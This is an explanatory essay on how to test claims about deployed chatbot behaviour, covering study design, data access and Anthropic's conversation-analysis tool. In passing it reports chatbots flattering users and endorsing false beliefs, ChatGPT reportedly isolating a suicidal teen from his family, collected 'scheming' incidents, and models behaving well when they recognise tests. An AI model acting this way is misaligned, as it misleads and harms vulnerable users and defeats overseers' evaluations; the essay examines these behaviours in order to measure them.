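# What it would take to test claims about AI behaviour across users and over time

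## What it takes to test a claim about how a chatbot behaves

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are consumer products built on large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text how to continue a piece of writing. Hundreds of millions of people use them every week for homework, code, advice and company. Companies, journalists, researchers and litigants make many claims about how these products behave, such as that they flatter people, that they feed delusions over long conversations, or that the new release is safer than the old one. Testing such claims is mostly a problem of measurement. Epidemiologists, who study which people fall ill, where and why, have long dealt with versions of this problem.

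A made-up example is the claim that a chatbot agrees with users' false beliefs more often in long conversations than in short ones, and that its newest version does so more than earlier versions. A reply "agrees" if it treats the belief as true.

The first half of this example claim resembles an admission in OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. The second half conflicts with the company's account of its product. In the same post, OpenAI credited GPT-5, then the new default model, with reducing sycophancy, the habit of flattering and agreeing. Two months later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported that a further update had reduced undesired responses by 65 to 80 percent. The example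 claim could therefore be half right, and a good test has to be able to show that.

### The model and the deployed chatbot

The word "chatbot" is ambiguous because it can refer to a model or to a system. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, reviewed hundreds of papers and more than 80 regulatory, technical and policy documents and found the definitions vague about where a model ends and a system begins. They propose that a model consists of its trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and its architecture (the arrangement of calculations that uses those numbers). A system is the model plus other components, including an interface. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses a similar definition, under which GPT-5 is a model and ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, content processing and web access. A deployed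 chatbot is a system in this sense, since it is the product a user meets, with its hidden instructions, memory, tools and safety filters.

Those extra parts change what the user reads. Claude's apps begin every conversation with a system prompt, a block of standing instructions that Anthropic revises from time to time. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the revisions do not apply to the API, which programmers use to send text to a model from their own software. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes about earlier warning signs that ChatGPT can use in a later chat when there is a serious safety concern. A tester who sends isolated prompts through the API would miss the effect of these notes.

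In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent identical prompts to seven chatbots through their web interfaces and to the closest matching models through the API. Scores averaged 3.4 percentage points lower in the interface. One of their tests measures sycophancy by pairing a real post, in which someone asks whether they behaved badly, with a rewritten version that reverses who was in the wrong. It counts how often the model sides with the poster both times. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so 28.4 percentage points more often in the interface than through the API.

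Testers can't apply a fixed correction to API results, because the product sometimes behaves worse than the API and sometimes better. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each, in which another model played a user drifting into conspiracy theories or delusion. ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much bad behaviour through the API as in the chat interface, while ChatGPT-5 was somewhat worse in the interface. With only fourteen conversations per condition, the sizes of these gaps are rough, but their direction clearly differs between the two models. Outsiders also can't easily recreate the product through the API. When Wang and colleagues added publicly circulated copies of the system prompts to their API requests, the average gap in accuracy only fell from 6.5 points to 6.4.

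Neither team could verify that the interface and the API served exactly the same model, so different models may explain part of the gap. This hardly matters when testing a claim about the product, because the API result is a poor stand-in either way.

Claims about models are legitimate as long as they aren't extended to the products built on those models. For instance, *All four leading LLMs talk more than they listen* (2026) ran four models with content filtering at the minimum setting, attributed the observed behaviour to the models, and warned that commercial assistants built on them may behave differently. The example claim, however, mentions users and their conversations, so it is about a deployed chatbot.

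### What a single transcript can establish

Suppose someone posts a screenshot in which a chatbot, two hundred messages into a conversation, congratulates a user on disproving relativity. If the screenshot is genuine, the behaviour can occur. For a very serious harm, one case may justify an investigation.

A screenshot doesn't show how often a behaviour occurs, because it leaves out the total number of conversations. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) gathered 183,420 transcripts posted on X, either as screenshots or as share links (which are harder to fake), and identified 698 incidents related to "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that nobody gave the system. Dividing incidents by transcripts gives 0.4 percent, but this is not the rate of scheming in ordinary use, because the researchers searched for scheming-related keywords and people tend to post conversations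 they find remarkable.

Chatbots also generate text partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a different answer an hour later. In the audit by Wang and colleagues, two runs of the same standard test question in the chat interface were both right or both wrong only 94.8 percent of the time. Open-ended conversations have more room to diverge, since each reply shapes what the user writes next. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critique of research on scheming, argues that anecdotes are easy to cherry-pick, so an example should come with a count of how often the behaviour appeared and a description of the circumstances.

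### Four kinds of claim

According to *Study Design in Clinical and Epidemiologic Research*, epidemiology aims to describe, to find causes and to predict. Most claims about chatbot behaviour are descriptive or causal. The descriptive claims are about how common a behaviour is, how it differs between users, or whether it is changing.

Prevalence is the share of conversations, or of users, in which a behaviour occurs. A claim about prevalence needs a known population and a sample from it. The population has to have edges. Baumeister, Kocher and colleagues (2026), in *Cross‐Sectional Studies*, a methods tutorial for medical researchers, define it by person, place and time, which for a chatbot might mean all conversations by adult users in Canada in March. In a random sample every member of that population has a known chance of selection. A convenience sample consists of whatever was easiest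 to get, such as volunteers, and it misleads when taking part is related to the behaviour under study. (How many conversations a sample needs, and what mistakes in labelling them do to the result, are separate problems.)

The measured prevalence of a behaviour also depends on whether one counts conversations or users. Suppose 990 of a chatbot's 1,000 users hold one conversation each and the other 10 hold a hundred each. If the chatbot agrees with a false belief in every conversation with those 10 users and in no others, it is correct to report the prevalence as either about 50 percent of conversations or 1 percent of users.

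More seriously, the example claim can appear true of a chatbot whose behaviour does not change with conversation length. Suppose the chatbot endorses one false statement in twenty, at random, however long the conversation has been going. The chance of at least one endorsement is about 10 percent in a conversation with two false statements and about 87 percent in one with forty. If longer conversations contain more false statements, a count per conversation will therefore make the chatbot seem to get worse with length. It makes more sense to count endorsements per false statement, which requires someone to find the false statements, including those the chatbot corrected.

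Testing a claim about differences between users requires facts about those users, such as their age, country, health or how heavily they use the product. Such differences also matter for the example claim, although it does not mention them. People who talk to a chatbot for four hours at a stretch probably differ from those who ask it for recipes, so a comparison of long conversations with short ones is partly a comparison of these two groups.

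Testing a claim about change requires dated records that include the model version, and often the records must also be linked. Dates alone are not enough, because companies update products without renaming them. Kirgis and colleagues compared their October 2025 results for ChatGPT-5 through the API with an earlier benchmark's August results from the same endpoint. In August, bad behaviour outweighed good by roughly ten to one, and by October good outweighed bad by a similar ratio. Pooling the two months under the name "ChatGPT-5" would have given a result that matched neither.

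Records from the same user need to be linked because the mix of users changes too. A fresh random sample of users every month can show that agreement with false beliefs rose after a release, but not whether the same people now get more agreement or the release attracted people who state more false beliefs. Following the same users can distinguish between these explanations. A chatbot's behaviour can also change within a conversation, so each record needs to keep its messages in order. In the chat interface, ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5 referred the simulated user to outside help about equally often overall, but ChatGPT-4o did so mostly near the start and ChatGPT-5 increasingly towards the end.

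Causal claims need a comparison group of users or conversations that match the others in every way that matters except the suspected cause. Without one, a third factor may be producing the pattern. For example, a user who is already losing touch with reality might both write for longer and state more false beliefs in ways that invite the chatbot to agree. This problem arises in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026), which studied the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. Messages declaring romantic interest, and messages in which the chatbot described itself as sentient, were much more common in longer conversations, but the researchers left open whether such messages prolong the conversation or result from its length. The most dependable way to get a fair comparison group is a randomised trial,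 which assigns people to conditions by chance.

Strictly, the example claim is only about how often the behaviour occurs, not why. But a company that responded by capping the length of conversations would be assuming that length causes the behaviour, so in practice that assumption needs testing too. Testing each part of the claim requires the following.

| Part of the example claim | What has to be found out | Data required |
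|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | How often the chatbot agrees when a user states a false belief, in long and in short conversations | A defined population of conversations, and a random sample from it with full text and message order |
| Differences between users | Whether people who hold long conversations differ from the rest, and whether the gap remains among similar users | Facts about users, attached to their conversations |
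| Change | Whether the newest version agrees more than the one before, including with the same users | Records with dates and model versions from before and after the release, linked by user |
| Cause | Whether length, or the new version, produces the extra agreement | A comparison group that differs only in length or version, ideally through assignment by chance |

### Record-level, aggregate and linked data

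A conversation record is the stored text of one exchange between a user and a chatbot, and details about it. According to *Grounding AI Policy* (Nicholas, 2024), these details may include the time, a session identifier, the system version, errors and refusals, and sometimes the user's identifier, device and location. Record-level data let a researcher read or analyse each conversation separately. Aggregate data are counts, percentages and summaries computed over many conversations, without the conversations themselves. Linked records are record-level data with a marker showing which conversations come from the same unnamed user.

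Whoever holds the records can compute any aggregate from them, but nobody can reconstruct the records from the aggregates. Readers can't learn from a published table of conversation topics how often the chatbot endorsed a false belief at message 80. Someone with linked records could calculate that figure and how it changed for the same users after an update.

The companies hold by far the most record-level data, and they can usually link one person's conversations because people use the products through accounts. Anthropic (2026) describes data on real use as "concentrated in a handful of labs". But Nicholas found that many services offer some business customers an arrangement under which the company stores no conversations. Users can hold copies of their own histories, and outside researchers have what users give them. WildChat, a public collection, came from people who let researchers keep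 their conversations in return for free access to ChatGPT. Moore and colleagues studied 19 histories containing 391,562 messages in all. These are linked records, since each history spans many conversations by one person, but they come from people who reported harm, so they cannot be used to estimate prevalence among users in general.

Anyone can download aggregate statistics on ChatGPT use from *OpenAI Signals v3.0* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) under an open licence. The data contain no message text. OpenAI (2026) publishes figures only for sufficiently large groups, adds random noise to protect individuals, and leaves out users with a declared age under 18, so the data can't be used to test claims about minors. In a pilot in spring 2026, three outside research groups used Anthropic's analysis tool to investigate their own questions across roughly 250,000 Claude conversations.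 They received categories and percentages, but never saw the conversations.

Information about users is the most scattered. Companies have some, such as self-reported age, and release it as group totals. For example, OpenAI's *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work* tracks the share of messages from people aged 35 and over in 111 countries. Clinics and survey teams are more likely than companies to have health records and loneliness scores, but they do not have the conversations. The Center for Humane Technology, a campaigning nonprofit that has been asking researchers what they lack, wants transcripts that follow an anonymised user across sessions and that researchers can link to such information. For the example claim, the company that makes the chatbot holds the closest thing to a full set of dated, version-labelled and linked records of ordinary users, and it decides who else may use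 those records.

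## Four views on who should hold the data and who should run the tests

Almost no one who has written about this arrangement is satisfied with it. Even Anthropic, which benefits from it, wrote in August 2026 that more of the data should be widely available and that AI companies can't work out AI's effects on society alone. People disagree about how to fix it. Some want companies to keep the conversations and answer outsiders' questions about them, while others want outsiders to be able to work directly with the records. Some academics would rather collect conversations from users. A group of privacy researchers cares less about who holds the data than about what anyone may publish from it. Several organisations hold more than one of these views, and most have something to gain from the outcome.

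### Companies keep the conversations and outsiders ask the questions

Users tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages, and every extra copy of those conversations can leak. If outsiders send their questions to the company and get totals back, no one else has to read the conversations. OpenAI summed up this approach in its February 2026 account of its Signals statistics: "We share patterns, not people." Automated systems sort the messages, so nobody has to read private conversations to produce the figures.

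The other argument is coverage. Anthropic says outsiders must choose between company reports, which reflect real use but often address the company's own questions, and public datasets, which anyone can study but which lean towards casual use. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026), by the Stanford group in Anthropic's spring pilot, used a random sample of conversations from Claude's free and paid consumer plans. It found that in over half of them people were delegating work that affects others or is hard to undo, a pattern that a collection of casual chats could easily have missed. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly give AI low-stakes tasks.

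Anthropic gives outsiders more control over what is studied than OpenAI does. OpenAI decides what Signals measures, while the Stanford group, a laboratory at Oxford, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, chose their own questions in Anthropic's pilot. Under the contracts, Anthropic could review their work only for user privacy, information that would help people misuse Claude, the company's confidential information, and accuracy. The researchers could publish findings that were inconvenient for the company. In an appendix, Anthropic reports that the corrections it requested concerned how the write-ups described its tool, and that it released the exact outputs its partners had received. It also admits that the pilot was slow and expensive, and that errors in sorting conversations are hard to catch when nobody can read the conversations.

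Google also publishes research on its own users. *What Google's new AI study tells us* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a July report that drew on 15 million anonymised conversations from more than 150 countries.

Users can't assume that nobody reads their conversations just because the data stays with the company. Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, reported that OpenAI pays people to read real chats. This doesn't contradict OpenAI's statement about Signals, which covers only how the company produces its public figures.

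Companies also have commercial reasons to keep the records to themselves. Nicholas noted that usage data might reveal unsavoury uses of a product, and that competitors could use a chatbot's outputs to copy it cheaply. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish, for fear of exposing trade secrets. That dispute was about evaluations and the pilot was about usage data, but in both cases the company has a say in what outsiders may reveal.

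### Outsiders work with the records themselves

The Center for Humane Technology argues that usage statistics and summaries don't show how a relationship between a user and a chatbot develops, which is what researchers most need to see. Its main example is Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025 after months of using ChatGPT. According to the Center's account of the filings in his family's lawsuit, he began using ChatGPT for homework in late 2024, and over the following months it became a confidant, discouraged him from talking to his family, and mentioned suicide six times more often than he did. A monthly table of topics would count his early conversations under schoolwork and his later ones under something else, and no reader could tell that they came from the same boy.

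The public knows about these conversations only because his family looked for them and then sued. The Center calls the case an extreme example of a much broader pattern, and argues in part that outsiders have no way to find out how broad that pattern is.

Researchers can partly get around the lack of records by having one AI play the user and another respond. The Center objects that, without a large set of real conversations for comparison, nobody can tell whether simulated users behave like real ones. Models are also getting better at recognising tests and behaving well in them. Records of ordinary use avoid that problem because the model isn't being tested.

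The Center also argues that companies can withdraw their goodwill. It describes existing partnerships as one-off, time-limited and available mainly to people with inside contacts. A partner has to trust that the company has handed over complete data, and may hesitate to publish unflattering findings. A company may also be reluctant to share data if its competitors don't. The Center therefore wants the industry to build a shared system that lets researchers study and compare data from many companies.

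The Center doesn't make it entirely clear what it wants this system to return. It asks for transcripts, but one of the systems it cites as models is Sentinel, the US Food and Drug Administration's drug-safety system, in which hospitals and insurers keep the health data and send back only answers. This is close to what Anthropic already does, except that many institutions take part. Another, UK Biobank, gives approved researchers access to health data on half a million volunteers, which is much closer to handing over transcripts. The Center acknowledges the privacy risks but considers it riskier to leave the data solely with the companies. It doesn't estimate the size of either risk.

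Calls for access predate the Raine case. In August 2024, Nicholas, writing for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US civil liberties group, complained that companies offered no information on how people used their products. Policymakers therefore couldn't tell which of the chatbot failures they read about as possibilities were actually happening. One of his examples was Google's decision to stop its Gemini chatbot from answering questions about elections, shortly after researchers found that leading chatbots often got election information wrong. Without usage data, nobody could tell whether this mostly prevented misinformation or mostly made it harder for people to inform themselves.

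Nicholas considered several remedies, including laws that would require companies to share chat logs, somewhat as the EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online services to share data with researchers. But he warned that technical safeguards might not reduce the privacy risk enough to justify direct access. He also left user identifiers out of his proposal because they make it too easy to work out who someone is. Records can't be linked without them, so he was asking for much less than the Center for Humane Technology now wants. Companies have since begun to publish the kind of statistics he asked for.

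The Center for Humane Technology has a stake in this debate. It served as an expert consultant to the Raine family's legal team in the family's lawsuit against OpenAI, though it discloses this and says it does not write on the family's behalf. Its Humane Evals programme, which supports research on how AI affects people, would also benefit directly from better data.

### Researchers collect conversations from users

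Users can usually export their own conversations, so researchers can collect data from them without waiting for a company or a legislature. *Beyond Red Teaming*, published by Tech Policy Press in autumn 2023, argued for this approach. Zeve Sanderson and Joshua Tucker of New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics wrote it after long experience of collecting social media data. A US bill to make platforms share data with researchers had made little progress since 2021. Sanderson and Tucker still wanted legislation, but thought AI was developing too fast to wait for it.

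Researchers who collect data from consenting users can also ask about their age, beliefs and lives outside the chat, and so study how a person's conversations relate to the rest of their life. This is hard to do with chat logs alone. Sanderson and Tucker thought that privacy was simpler here than on social media, where a donated feed includes posts by people who never agreed to take part. Under OpenAI's terms at the time, users owned both their prompts and the replies. Their view seems too simple to me as a general account of privacy, because people also write to chatbots about their children, patients and partners.

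 They have not agreed to anything.

Sanderson and Tucker still wanted companies to have a role, and asked them to make it easy for users to donate their data. Without that help, researchers have to build browser plug-ins, which capture almost nothing from phones, and companies can threaten to sue, as happened to NYU researchers who studied Facebook. Easier donation would also improve the sample, because fewer people would drop out. They argued that companies would benefit too, because otherwise the public would hear mostly from red-teamers, people who deliberately try to make a chatbot misbehave.

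The leaders of the AI Observatory, a public platform that pools consented conversations from seven earlier datasets, put more weight on checking the companies' figures. In *We still don't know how people are really using AI* (MIT Technology Review, August 2026), Guo quotes one of them, Anka Reuel of Stanford, on company reports: "There is no independent source to corroborate it." Her co-lead, Shayne Longpre, adds that no single company's report gives a complete account. Even an imperfect outside collection can help check the companies' figures, because any disagreement with them would need explaining.

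The Center for Humane Technology supports data donation as well as company access because it doubts that the companies will cooperate. It worries that donated collections stay small, but recent ones are larger. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) used chat histories from 2,626 paid US volunteers, containing more than 1.1 million prompts, and Epoch AI's *AI adoption and use* includes ChatGPT histories from 5,000 members of a US survey panel.

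Sanderson and Tucker concede that researchers can't directly measure how donors differ from other users, so they can't correct for it. This is the method's main weakness, and recruiting more donors does not fix it. Academics who run such projects also have a stake in the method, because it lets them work without a company's permission.

### Nothing comes out without a formal privacy guarantee

Some privacy researchers think all these proposals rely too much on hope. They want differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that adding or removing any one record barely changes the probability of any published result. So someone who reads the results learns very little about whether a particular conversation was in the data or what it contained.

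Anthropic's tool instructs a language model to leave names and other identifying details out of its summaries. In *Urania*, Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025) accept that such instructions can work reasonably well. But nobody can prove that a model will follow them, and the next version may behave differently. They designed an alternative whose privacy guarantee holds however the model behaves.

Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, argue that several weak protections don't add up to a strong one, and support this with an attack that extracted medical details from a local copy of Anthropic's tool. They also insist that privacy has to hold for unusual people as well as for the average user, since a system that protects nearly everyone can still expose the person an attacker is looking for.

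Anthropic had commissioned a privacy audit of its pilot from Imperial College London, and the auditors could not re-identify any users. Annamalai and colleagues argue that the audit didn't consider an outside researcher, or an acquaintance of one, who knows a study's design and plants conversations in the data. When they reported this attack to Anthropic, the company commented on how feasible it was, acknowledged the overall risk and described defences it was exploring. Annamalai and colleagues don't expect those defences to be enough without a formal guarantee.

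Neither paper explicitly calls for a ban on publishing anything else, but their reasoning implies one. A strict ban would restrict donated transcripts more than company summaries, because publishing a conversation word for word can't satisfy differential privacy. Li (2026) has already documented re-identification in interview transcripts that Anthropic released. But donors can knowingly accept a risk that ordinary users never agreed to.

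Annamalai and colleagues concede that the guarantee makes results less useful, often most of all for outliers and underrepresented groups, which is a problem for anyone studying rare harms.

All of *Urania*'s authors worked at Google Research, and Google competes with Anthropic. Peter Kairouz of Google is an author of both *Urania* and *CLIOPATRA*, so the two papers are not fully independent of each other. But rivalry can't be the whole explanation, because *CLIOPATRA* also judges the system behind Google's July report to be vulnerable.

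Google holds two of the four views. It keeps its users' conversations, and in *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026) its researchers applied Urania to them, calling differential privacy the gold standard. Google Research's *Toward provably private insights into AI use* goes further and proposes that outsiders be able to verify what the company's servers do with the data. OpenAI is partly in the same position, since it adds differentially private noise to Signals. Adding noise is easier for OpenAI than for Anthropic, because Signals contains only numbers, while Anthropic's tool also produces written descriptions.

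### The questions that divide them

Part of this disagreement is about values, such as how much privacy risk is worth taking to discover a harm early. But much of it depends on questions that evidence can help answer.

1. Can summaries computed inside a company test claims about behaviour? Anthropic's partners learned a good deal from categories and percentages. The Center for Humane Technology thinks that researchers have to see how conversations unfold.
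2. How many conversations does a reliable rate need? The companies have far more than anyone else, but this matters less if a few thousand well-chosen conversations are enough.
3. How closely do public and donated conversations resemble ordinary use? Even supporters of donation expect some bias, so the issue is which claims survive it.
4. Can conversation records be anonymous and still useful? The Center for Humane Technology hopes for a common standard for removing identifying details. The authors of *CLIOPATRA* doubt that removing details can ever be enough.
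5. Do researchers need to follow the same users and the same chatbot over time? If so, leaving out user identifiers, as Nicholas did, has a large cost. Urania's guarantee would also need extending, because it protects single conversations and a person may have hundreds.
6. What can only a controlled experiment show? All four camps argue mainly about records of things that have already happened. If such records can't separate causes from coincidences, better access to them won't settle causal claims.
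7. What do users have to consent to, and when does an ethics board have to approve the research? Donors agree to take part in a study, whereas most people whose chats a company analyses have only accepted its terms.
8. Can research be independent when the company controls access? Anthropic points to contracts that protect inconvenient findings. The Center for Humane Technology points out that researchers may still censor themselves if they depend on a company's goodwill.

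## Whether summaries computed inside a company can test claims about behaviour

Anthropic Insights, the tool used in the spring pilot, is a good test case for how much outsiders can learn from totals. Anthropic published the tool's design and many of its prompts in 2024, under its original name, Clio, and has since written frankly about the tool's errors.

### From one conversation to a percentage

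Suppose a woman asks Claude to help her write to her landlord about damp in her flat. Ten messages in, she mentions headaches, which she blames on her neighbour's wi-fi router. Claude tells her that the evidence doesn't support this. She brings it up several more times, and at message 40 Claude agrees that the router is probably the cause and suggests moving her bed. This is the behaviour described in the example claim, but it occurs in a long conversation that is mostly about something else.

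Her conversation first has to get into the sample. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe two ways of drawing one. Anthropic can pick conversations at random, which gives long and short ones the same chance. Or it can pick Claude's replies at random and keep the conversations they came from, which favours long conversations because they contain more replies. Imagine that 90 of 100 conversations contain two replies each and the other 10 contain 42 each, and that Claude agrees with a false belief in half of the long conversations and in none of the short ones. Sampling conversations gives a prevalence of 5 percent. Sampling replies could give as much as 35 percent, because 420 of the 600 replies belong to long conversations. (The result would be lower if Claude often gave in late, since the tool reads only as far as the sampled reply.)

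Claude then reads the transcript and answers a set of questions, which Anthropic calls facets, that the researchers wrote in advance. Some facets offer a fixed list of answers or ask for a number, and the software tallies the results. Others are open-ended and take more work. In the 2024 version, a standard open-ended facet asked for the user's overall request, and the prompt limited Claude to two sentences without names. For the woman with the damp flat, the answer might be that the user wanted help with a letter to a landlord, which leaves out the headaches. Tamkin and colleagues checked 200 such summaries by hand and judged 96 percent of them accurate. The main error was leaving out some of the requests in a long conversation with several topics.

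Next, a separate model converts each open-ended answer into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers, so that answers with similar meanings get similar numbers. The k-means algorithm then sorts the embeddings into k groups, or clusters. It starts with k centre points, assigns every answer to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its answers, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. Analysts choose k, which can be in the thousands. Anthropic keeps its values of k secret because spammers could use them to work out how much coordinated abuse could pass without forming its own cluster.

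The software drops any cluster with too few conversations or too few accounts. For each remaining cluster, Claude reads 50 answers from inside it and the 50 nearest answers outside it, then writes a short description and a name. Claude also groups the clusters into broader categories. The woman's conversation might be one of 900 under "Draft complaint letters about rental housing repairs". Researchers receive the names, descriptions and sizes of the clusters, and tables that cross one facet with another. In 2024 the whole process cost about $49 per 100,000 conversations.

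Nobody reading that cluster's name would suspect that it contains a case of Claude endorsing a false belief. To find such cases, a researcher would have had to choose a question in advance, such as "Does the assistant agree with a false belief that the user has stated?" The woman's conversation would then count as a "yes", and the researcher could see how the share of yeses varies with the number of messages. The counts still wouldn't show that Claude corrected her first and gave way later, unless another question covered that. The Center for Humane Technology's complaint that summaries hide how conversations unfold is therefore only partly right, because a summary can capture a sequence of events if someone thought of that sequence beforehand.

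### What the three groups did with it

In the pilot, Anthropic ran each outside group's questions on a separate sample from April and May 2026. Stanford and Oxford studied ordinary Claude.ai chats. METR studied sessions in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, from users who had agreed to let the company train on their data. Anthropic's staff then read every open-ended cluster and altered or removed some, mainly those describing how users had got around Claude's safeguards. The shares in the table come from Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026).

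| Group | Subject | Sample | Clusters altered or removed | Conversations in those clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | How people and Claude divide up work | About 250,000 Claude.ai conversations | 1.9% | 4.28% |
| Oxford | How people feel while using Claude, and how Claude behaves | About 250,000 Claude.ai conversations | 3.33% | 3.85% |
| METR | How much time coding agents save | About 250,000 Claude Code conversations | 1.8% | 2.96% |

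Oxford's figures leave out one entire facet, which Anthropic withheld because it strongly suspected that a badly phrased question had produced misleading descriptions.

A loss of 3 or 4 percent matters because many behaviours worth testing are rarer than that, and because the losses weren't random. Anyone studying how often people talk Claude out of its safeguards would be missing the most relevant clusters. The accounts of what Anthropic removed also differ. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* says the company removed conversations that broke its usage policies, which were fewer than 5 percent of the total, while Anthropic says it shared most of the clusters about misuse.

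Only Stanford has published its full results, in November 2026. METR's two running lists of its work, *Notes* and *Updates*, had no entry for the pilot in late November, and on 2 December Anthropic still described the Oxford and METR write-ups as unfinished. The public knows about those two studies only from a few sentences in Anthropic's announcement and from the clusters, which the company has released.

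Before Anthropic ran anything on Claude users' conversations, the groups tested their questions on WildChat, where they could read the transcripts. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* reports that the Stanford group labelled ten WildChat conversations by hand for each facet and compared its labels with those of a small Claude model. The model matched 56 percent of the group's labels at first, and the group rewrote the questions until it matched all of them. The perfect score is limited evidence that the questions work, because the group scored them on the same conversations it had used to improve them. Even on ten new conversations, a model that is wrong a quarter of the time would get all ten right about one time in eighteen.

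The group also ran its questions on 10,000 WildChat conversations, but there it measured only how widely the answers spread across the categories. It used normalised entropy, H/log K, where H is the Shannon entropy of the answers and K is the number of categories. The score is 0 if every conversation gets the same label and 1 if all the labels are equally common. The question that asked how critical a task was had a score of 0.75. A low score can show that a question is useless, but a high score isn't evidence of accuracy, since a model that chose labels at random would score close to 1.

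A question that worked on WildChat could still fail on Claude's users, because WildChat contains more casual and creative use. Anthropic reports that some questions did well in the WildChat trial but produced misleading categories in the real run.

The final Stanford study had 17 facets and produced 891 clusters. Most of its findings are about what users do. People led the work in 72 percent of conversations, with Claude assisting, and usually reworked Claude's output rather than copying it. Some findings are closer to claims about the chatbot. Claude taught the user something in 67 percent of the conversations to which that question applied. Friction, meaning anything that slowed the user down, occurred in 49.7 percent of all conversations. Its source was a hallucination, a false statement the model made up, in 8.3 percent of those conversations, or about 4 percent of the total.

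The question picked up only events that got in the user's way. It would miss a false statement that nobody noticed, so this result isn't Claude's rate of hallucination. The woman with the headaches eventually heard what she wanted to hear, so the moment when Claude gave in might not count as friction. If anything, Claude's earlier, correct replies caused the friction in her conversation.

Readers also need to check the denominators. Anthropic announced that people delegate consequential work in over half of Claude conversations. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* gives the figure as 56 percent of the conversations whose stakes the model could assess. Including the 34 percent of all conversations that contained no task to assess would lower the share to about 37 percent, which is still a lot of consequential work but not most of what people do with Claude.

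### How the tool can invent a problem

Anthropic's guidance for partners on interpreting open-ended clusters is unusually critical of the company's own product. Its first warning is about questions that demand a judgement on every conversation, because Claude will supply one even when the conversation offers nothing to judge. In Anthropic's made-up example, the question is about the user's attitude to running, and Claude might conclude from a request for book recommendations that the user dislikes running, since reading is a stationary activity. The problem is worst for questions about harm. A researcher who asked "Which false belief did the assistant encourage?" would probably get an answer even for a request for a soup recipe, and the resulting clusters would make Claude look terrible.

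Cluster names also tend to make behaviour sound worse than it is. Anthropic built the tool partly to catch abuse, so the naming prompt slightly favours names that clearly describe harmful behaviour. Claude's tendency to find fault when asked about harms adds to the effect. In Anthropic's examples, a correct answer without caveats can be labelled "overconfidence", and agreeing with the user can be labelled "uncritical sycophancy". This is a serious problem for the example claim, because users are often right, and a cluster called "uncritical sycophancy" might be full of cases where agreeing with them was correct.

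Two runs on the same conversations will also produce different clusters, because Claude words its answers a little differently each time. A behaviour may form one cluster in the first run and split into several in the next. If a cluster about health myths held 0.8 percent of conversations in April and 1.2 percent in May, we couldn't tell from those numbers alone whether people had discussed more health myths or the software had drawn the boundary differently. The software also assigns each conversation to only one cluster per open-ended facet, although Anthropic estimates that about a tenth of Claude.ai conversations cover several topics.

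The published accuracy figures measure how well the tool sorts conversations by topic, so they don't establish whether its summaries can test claims about behaviour. Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial conversations on 20 known topics, and the tool assigned 94 percent of them to the right one, compared with 5 percent expected from guessing. Its accuracy on artificial conversations about harmful subjects was 84 percent. Anthropic tells its partners not to cite these figures in support of clusters about Claude's behaviour or users' emotions, which the 2024 paper did not validate.

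The 2024 paper came closest when it checked Claude's ratings of how concerning a conversation was, on a scale from 1 to 5. Across 200 conversations, these had a rank correlation of 0.84 with human ratings. But rank correlation measures only whether two raters put the conversations in a similar order. If Claude rated nearly everything one point too high, the correlation would barely change, while the share of conversations rated 4 or more could be several times too large. Getting the order right is enough for comparing clusters, which is what the researchers wanted the scores for, but not for a claim about prevalence.

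Behaviour is also harder to label than topic. A few lines are usually enough to identify a conversation as being about tenancy law. To label an endorsement of a false belief, the model has to find the belief, determine that it is false, and distinguish agreement from politeness. If Claude endorsed a false statement because it had the facts wrong, a second copy of Claude may make the same mistake and miss the endorsement. Flattery should be easier to catch, because the chatbot is agreeing with something it would reject if a neutral person asked.

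### Fixed answers, and who checks them

Anthropic's remedies are sensible. Every question that might not apply should have an answer such as "nothing notable", or a separate classifier should first select the conversations where the question applies. Researchers should use fixed categories to count how often something happens. They can then use open-ended clusters to understand what each category contains.

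With these remedies, the tool could produce the rates needed to test the example claim. One numerical question could ask how many false statements the user made, with zero as an allowed answer, and another could ask how many of them Claude accepted. Crossing each question with conversation length would give total false statements and total acceptances for long and for short conversations. Dividing acceptances by false statements would then give the rate per false statement for each length. The Stanford group received two-way tables of this kind.

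In *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale*, conversations about high-stakes tasks averaged 12.4 turns, against 6.5 for trivial ones, so a comparison of long and short conversations is partly a comparison of different types of task. A two-way table can't separate the two effects. A researcher needs length, type of task and agreement in the same table. Anthropic could provide this, for instance by running the questions on high-stakes conversations alone. But each further split leaves fewer users in every cell, and the tool suppresses cells that fall below its minimum. Cells for very long conversations in which Claude accepted many false statements would be among the first suppressed. After the pilot's privacy audit, Anthropic said it would raise the minimums substantially.

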